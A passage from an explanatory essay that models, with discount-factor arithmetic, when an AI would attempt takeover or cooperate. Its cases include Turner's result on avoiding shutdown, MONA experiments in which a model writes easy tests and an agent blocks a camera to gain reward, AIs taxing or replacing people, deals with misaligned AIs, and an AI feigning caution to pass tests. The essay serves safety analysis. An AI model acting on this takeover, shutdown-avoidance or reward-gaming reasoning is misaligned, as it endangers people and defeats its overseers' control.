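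Besides having a long enough planning horizon, the AI must be able to plan, act on its plans consistently, care about results in the world, and judge that a takeover attempt is better than its alternatives. Carlsmith thinks the argument that AI systems will have long enough horizons is hazier than the arguments for most of the other conditions. Developers who want an AI to make money over the next year have reason to give it goals that cover a year, but no obvious reason to make it care about the whole future of the universe, as older arguments often assumed it would.

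The faster an AI could take over, the less patient it has to be for an attempt to be worthwhile. Suppose it can either cooperate and earn 1 unit a year forever, or attempt a takeover that takes n years and earns nothing during that time. The attempt has a one in five chance of earning the AI 10 units a year from then on, and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If the AI's yearly discount factor is δ, the attempt is better than cooperating when 0.2 × 10 × δⁿ is greater than 1, or δⁿ is greater than 0.5.

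| Time needed for the takeover | Yearly δ above which the AI attempts it |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.93 |
| 2 years | 0.71 |
| 1 month | 0.0002 |

In this example, more patience makes a takeover more attractive because the gains come later than the costs. A very fast takeover would attract even an extremely impatient AI. If the chance of success were below one in ten, no amount of patience would make the attempt worthwhile.

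In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result about agents that choose the best possible actions for a given reward function, which assigns a reward to each situation. They showed that when the discount factor δ is close enough to 1, most reward functions in certain environments make it best to keep as many long-run options open as possible.

For example, suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on. If it stays on, it passes through a corridor and can then remain forever in any of nine rooms. Suppose also that the shutdown state, the corridor and each room are given rewards at random. A very patient agent ignores the corridor and compares being shut down with the best of the nine rooms, so staying on is better for 90 per cent of reward functions. An agent with a δ near 0 compares being shut down only with the corridor,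 so staying on is better for 50 per cent.

This shows how patience can give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, even if its goal doesn't mention survival. It doesn't follow that 90 per cent of real AI systems would resist, because developers don't choose rewards at random and training doesn't produce perfect agents.

### Keeping horizons short

If distant goals make AI systems more dangerous, developers could try to train systems that don't pursue them. Researchers call this myopic training. Its simplest form sets the discount factor δ to 0, so that each action earns credit only for its immediate reward. But this training doesn't reinforce useful preparatory work whose reward comes later.

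In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to avoid this problem. An overseer rates how useful each action seems for the future, and this rating becomes part of the immediate reward. The action still earns no credit for later rewards, so the foresight comes from the overseer.

One experiment with MONA resembles Barak and Edelman's example of the AI programmer. A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests. If its programs pass honest tests 60 per cent of the time and easy ones every time, for example, writing easy tests earns more reward. Under MONA, the reward for writing tests depends on an overseer's rating and not on whether the program later passes them. If the overseer rates honest tests at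 0.8 and easy ones at 0.2, the model learns to write honest tests.

In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more boxes and collect extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

MONA's protection may make agents less capable wherever people are poor judges of long-term plans. An overseer may give a low rating to a good move whose purpose it can't see, as a beginner might when a chess program sacrifices its queen. Ordinary training could reinforce the move after seeing that it works, but MONA can't. If overseers try to make up for their poor judgment by basing ratings on how similar actions turned out, they bring back some of the incentive to manipulate outcomes. Careful ratings of every step may also be expensive.

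MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step, and it can't guarantee that the agent's aims are all short-term. A model that already had a distant goal could still earn high ratings by doing what the overseer wanted. MONA removes one way that training can create long-term schemes, but developers would need other methods to detect schemes that arose differently.

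## Whether a patient AI would cooperate with people

In the repeated games described earlier, players cooperate because their partners can retaliate. An AI far more capable than people might have nothing to fear from them, as the 2010 forum commenter accepted. The commenter's case for cooperation therefore depends on what the AI would lose if people stopped producing things for it.

### A superintelligence that taxes

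*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own. Nobody can punish the AI or escape from it. In each period it can buy the zinc, seize all of it, or take a moderate share, which Thompson calls taxation. Seizing everything yields the most zinc at first but leaves people little reason to produce more. Taxation leaves them enough to keep working.

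Suppose seizing everything brings the AI 10 units in the first period and 1 in every later period, while taxation brings 4 in every period.

1. Taxing forever is worth 4/(1 − δ).
2. Seizing everything is worth 10 + δ/(1 − δ).
3. Taxing is at least as good if 4 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to 9δ ≥ 6, so δ must be at least 2/3.

In general, the AI taxes if δ × (first seizure − later seizures) is at least (first seizure − moderate take). This condition has the same form as the threshold for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that the penalty for seizing is lost production instead of retaliation.

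The AI takes from people instead of trading with them. Thompson calls taxation "a kind of theft" because people get nothing in return. He also assumes that buying the zinc would bring the AI even less than the later seizures, so it never buys, however patient it is. An AI with a δ of 0.999 takes the same 4 units as one with a δ of 0.67. Patience gives the AI no reason to free people, and Thompson accepts that it might enslave them. He argues that it would then give its slaves food, medical care and education as far as this raised their output over time.

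A patient AI might also take a smaller share of what people produce so that they produce more. If people make 8 units when the AI takes half, and 12 when they trust it to take only 40 per cent, taking the smaller share raises its income from 4 units to 4.8.

People do better in some of Thompson's other cases. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has a reason to take less from them so that they stay. If people can punish theft severely, and doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

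In his last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People produce just enough to live on unless the AI pays in advance for more. Suppose a trade will be worth 4 to the AI when the goods arrive, and it could gain 3 now by ignoring people. It will pay in advance if it values later goods at least 3/4 as much as goods now. This is real trade, but it requires people to be free to withhold their work, because an AI that could force them to produce would not need to pay.

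### When replacing people pays better

Thompson's AI gets little after a total seizure because people produce less. But it might take over their land, energy and materials and use them itself. If using them yields v units in each later period, the AI will tax people rather than seize everything only if δ(10 − v) is at least 6.

| Yield per period after a total seizure | Smallest δ for taxation |
|---|---|
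| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | None |

If the yield is 4 or more, the AI gains 10 at the start and loses nothing later, so no degree of patience protects people.

Patience can even make things worse for people when replacing them takes time. Suppose an AI that clears people away gets 10 units at once, nothing for the next nine years, and 6 a year from the tenth year on. With a yearly δ below about 0.60, it clears people away for the immediate gain. Between 0.60 and about 0.95, it taxes them. Above that, it clears them away for the later income.

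Thompson thinks people would remain worth keeping because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates the principle in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
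|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence might similarly leave zinc production to people and save its computing power for harder problems, such as interstellar engineering.

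Participants in the 2010 forum debate had already found two gaps in this argument. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but the AI could instead dismantle them and build something more productive from the same matter. Trade could also leave the AI worse off, because a machine that thinks much faster than people might lose more by waiting for them than it would gain from their work.

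Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines took over much of their work. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed employed, but that wage no longer covered the cost of feed.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well: it might benefit from doing so, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately design for it. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, describes a talk in which Fox argued that people treat others well out of self-interest because other people can monitor,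 punish and reward them. Fox used horses as an example of the limits of this incentive. Cannon replied that the growing influence of the animal rights movement weakens the example. But that movement depends on people coming to care about animals, so it doesn't show that self-interest is enough.

Yudkowsky applies the objection to sunlight. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap to keep people alive, and Yudkowsky compares asking it to do so to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. People could trade for the light only by using it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

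The best replies rely on an AI's concern for people rather than on trade. Some readers pointed to an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that an AI might care about people slightly. Slight concern could be enough if keeping them alive takes so few resources. Other readers answered that an AI might care too little to give up what it would gain by dismantling the Earth, or might care about a distorted version of human welfare that people would hate.

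Another reader argued that sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources and would show other superintelligences, perhaps on distant planets, that it doesn't betray those who helped it. This argument does require great patience. If the first such meeting is a million years away, an AI with a yearly δ of 0.9999 gives the benefit a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. With a δ of 0.99999, the weight is about one in 22,000, which could justify giving up a two-billionth of its income. The other superintelligences might also consider people too weak to bargain with, in which case killing people would not damage the AI's reputation.

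The argument that an AI would cooperate with people in order to trade with them is stronger for the period before it can replace them. Farmers look after honeybees because pollinating crops another way would be expensive, and an AI might similarly need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. That protects people only until the AI has machines that do the work more cheaply, and a patient AI can wait for them.

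### Patience as a reason to wait

Suppose a seizure of power would be worth 100 to an AI, and an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding now and a 60 per cent chance in five years. An attempt now is worth 10. With a yearly discount factor δ of 0.95, waiting is worth 0.95⁵ × 60, or about 46, so the AI waits. With a δ of 0.6, waiting is worth only about 5, so it acts now. The AI waits if δ is above about 0.70.

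An impatient AI that tries to seize power early will probably fail and give people a warning, while a patient one can behave perfectly for five years first. Suppose the AI receives 1 unit of value for each year it cooperates. At a δ of 0.95, cooperating forever is worth 20, which is more than an attempt now, but cooperating for five years and then seizing power is worth about 51. Someone who knew only the AI's present chance of success would wrongly expect it to cooperate indefinitely.

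As the AI grows stronger, people would also have to give it more to secure permanent peace. If its chance of success stayed at 10 per cent, anything above 0.5 a year would keep it cooperating, but once the chance reaches 60 per cent, they would have to give it more than 3 a year.

People who expect this have a reason to shut the AI down while they still can, and an AI that expects to be shut down has a reason to act sooner. Both sides might prefer a lasting agreement, but the AI can't easily prove that it will keep its word once it is stronger. Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, lists commitment problems like this among the reasons rational states go to war.

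The risk of replacement can also remove the reason to wait. Suppose developers have a 50 per cent chance each year of replacing the AI with one that has different goals. An AI with a δ of 0.95 then gives next year's benefits a weight of 0.475. Waiting five years is worth about 1.5, compared with 46 without the risk of replacement, so even this patient AI acts now. In this example, it stops waiting once the yearly risk exceeds about 26 per cent.

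Frequently replacing AI systems therefore has mixed effects. It makes a patient AI more likely to act early, when it will probably fail, although a failed attempt could still do serious harm. It also makes a long relationship less valuable. Thompson's AI would seize everything instead of taxing, because 0.475 is below 2/3. Both effects are weaker if the AI expects its successors to share its goals, since they could continue its plans.

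### Whether an AI with no natural lifespan would be patient

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to tax people because it has no natural lifespan. People can back up software, so nearly all of an AI's existence could lie in the future. He argues that this would compel it to value later outcomes far more than a human would.

Freedom from ageing removes one reason to discount, but the effect may be small. Someone with a δ of 0.95 and a 1 per cent chance of dying each year gives a benefit next year a weight of about 0.94, compared with 0.95 without the risk of death. In Rogers's evolutionary model, even a fourfold difference in life expectancy hardly changed the discount curve. An immortal AI could still care little about its long future, since a yearly δ of 0.5 would give it an effective horizon of only two years.

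An AI without a natural lifespan may still face a high risk of replacement, retraining or shutdown. A backup protects its interests only if somebody runs it again with the same goals. But some goals would make the AI's own survival less important. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips to exist, whether or not it was there to see them, would care about the chance that somebody keeps making them.

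Thinking faster could make an AI less patient in calendar time. Suppose it thinks 100 times as fast as a person, and its discount factor δ is 0.95 for each year's worth of human thinking. It would do 100 years' worth in a calendar year, so it would weight a benefit a year away by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. This would matter most in its dealings with people, who would seem extremely slow to it. But speed doesn't determine how an AI discounts, and it might instead discount by calendar time or not at all.

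Thompson's claim is more plausible for an AI that already rules the world, since nobody could replace it. But such an AI would have the time and power to build machines that do people's work, and its patience would no longer protect people once it had those machines.

### Legal rights as a basis for trade

People might do better to make cooperation attractive while they still have bargaining power. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An earlier summary of the paper compares the present situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would harm both. An AI that can't own anything has little to lose from such a conflict. With legal rights, it could make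 many small trades with people, and both sides would lose the gains from future trades if they fought.

Small trades reduce how much either side has to trust the other. An AI that does work worth 100 before its client pays could lose all 100, but it could lose only 1 if the client pays after each hundredth of the work. Small trades don't make seizing power any less rewarding, though, so the AI still has to be patient enough to value the relationship more than what it could gain by seizing power. Even then, as in the folk theorem, peace is possible but not guaranteed.

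The proposal also requires trust in the courts. AI systems have to believe that judges would rule in their favour against a human and that officials would enforce the ruling. People have to believe that courts could still enforce rulings against AI systems, which becomes less likely as those systems gain power. In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute, Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations and nation-states already have these rights. But courts can enforce rulings on a corporation through the people who run it, and an AI might have no such people.

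Property rights could also speed up the shift in power. A patient AI might end up with most of the capital, as the most patient household does in the models inspired by Ramsey. Without stealing anything, it could persuade people to accept bad bargains until they owned very little. *AI Rights for Human Safety* itself calls these rights "not a panacea" and identifies many ways catastrophic conflict could still arise.

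### Deals with early AI systems

In 2025 several AI safety researchers proposed making deals with misaligned AIs (those with goals their developers didn't intend) before they are strong enough to take over. A company would pay such an AI to reveal its goals, work honestly on safety research, or help catch more dangerous systems later. Because an AI can't enforce a contract in court, a foundation would hold the money and look after the AI's interests. The foundation would withhold most of the payment until people could check that the AI had kept its side of the deal.

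The reasoning goes back at least to Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. Shulman argued that an AI that isn't confident of winning has less motive to fight, particularly if people would give up little by meeting its demands and can credibly promise to do so.

The risk of replacement favors cooperation, because an early AI that will soon be obsolete has little chance of gaining power itself. It could secretly help a later AI take over and hope for a reward, but the two can't negotiate in advance, and the later AI may have different goals. Developers could make shared goals less likely by changing the training data between generations.

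How patient an AI must be to cooperate depends on when people reward it. Suppose an attempt to seize power has a 1 per cent chance of success, and success is worth 100 units to the AI, so the attempt is worth 1. People offer it 5 units to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they will keep their promise. If the reward is immediate, the offer is worth 2.5, and the AI accepts. If the reward comes after ten years, the AI accepts only if its yearly discount factor, δ, is at least about 0.91. Training an AI to have a short horizon would therefore make it less likely to wait for a chance to seize power, but also less likely to cooperate in return for a delayed reward.

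Paying an impatient AI sooner would make it more likely to cooperate, but people might then have to pay before they knew whether its work was honest. They could pay part of the sum early for anything they can check immediately, such as proof that the AI is misaligned.

Trust is probably a bigger obstacle. If the AI in the example thought there was only a 10 per cent chance of payment, even an immediate offer of 5 would be worth just 0.5, and it would refuse. The AI has good reason to doubt offers, because people control nearly everything it reads and may test it with fake ones. Negotiating is also risky, because its developers may retrain it if it admits to having the wrong goals. By default, it will also forget the conversation while they keep a record.

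One critic compared making deals with misaligned AIs to negotiating with terrorists. Defenders replied that people refuse to pay ransoms because refusing discourages threats, whereas if an AI is already misaligned, people are better off when it reveals this.

### Paying risk-averse AIs

Some AIs would refuse any price that people could afford. An AI that values every extra unit of resources equally, and has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, would want more than half the universe to cooperate. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, suggests training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Its main example is an AI with this utility function, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars:

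u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

With $100, the AI has a utility of 0.63. No amount of money can raise this above 1, so taking over the universe is worth little more to the AI than a few hundred dollars.

Suppose the AI would succeed in taking over with probability p if it tried, and would get nothing if it failed. An attempt is worth about p. If the AI thinks there is a probability q that people will pay it x dollars for cooperating, cooperating is worth q(1 − e^(−0.01x)). The AI cooperates if x is greater than −100 ln(1 − p/q). The table shows the payment needed when the AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over.

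| AI's confidence that people will pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $82 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 50% or less | No sum is enough |

The AI's patience matters much less than whether it trusts people to pay. *Risk-Averse AIs* assumes that the AI discounts future money by 10 per cent a year. The $394 is then worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day, or a single payment of $633 after five years. If the AI discounted money by 50 per cent a year, the payment after five years would have to be about $3,000, which a company could still easily afford. But if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, no amount of money will change its choice. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends that companies pay their AI systems, since small payments would let the companies build a long record of keeping promises.

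This level of risk aversion isn't essential. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01 would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for very capable work. But an AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 if it were nearly certain to succeed, rather than work for a larger but less certain payment.

Payment can stop working as an AI grows more powerful. An AI that has a 10 per cent chance of taking over and is 51 per cent confident of being paid needs only $22 to cooperate. If its chance of taking over rises to 60 per cent and its confidence stays the same, it will rebel whatever people offer. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that payment would fail with an AI that was almost certain to win. The hope is that earlier systems, which are less sure of success, would accept payment to help make later ones safe.

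It is also unclear whether training would make an AI cautious. Developers could offer a model real choices, such as $4 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10, and reward it for taking the $4. After training it with prizes below $1,000, they could test it with prizes of up to $100,000. But they can't safely test whether it would turn down a real chance to take over the world. A patient AI with large ambitions could pass all the other tests by pretending to be cautious, because taking the $4 means giving up only $1 on average, a small loss for an AI waiting for a much larger prize.
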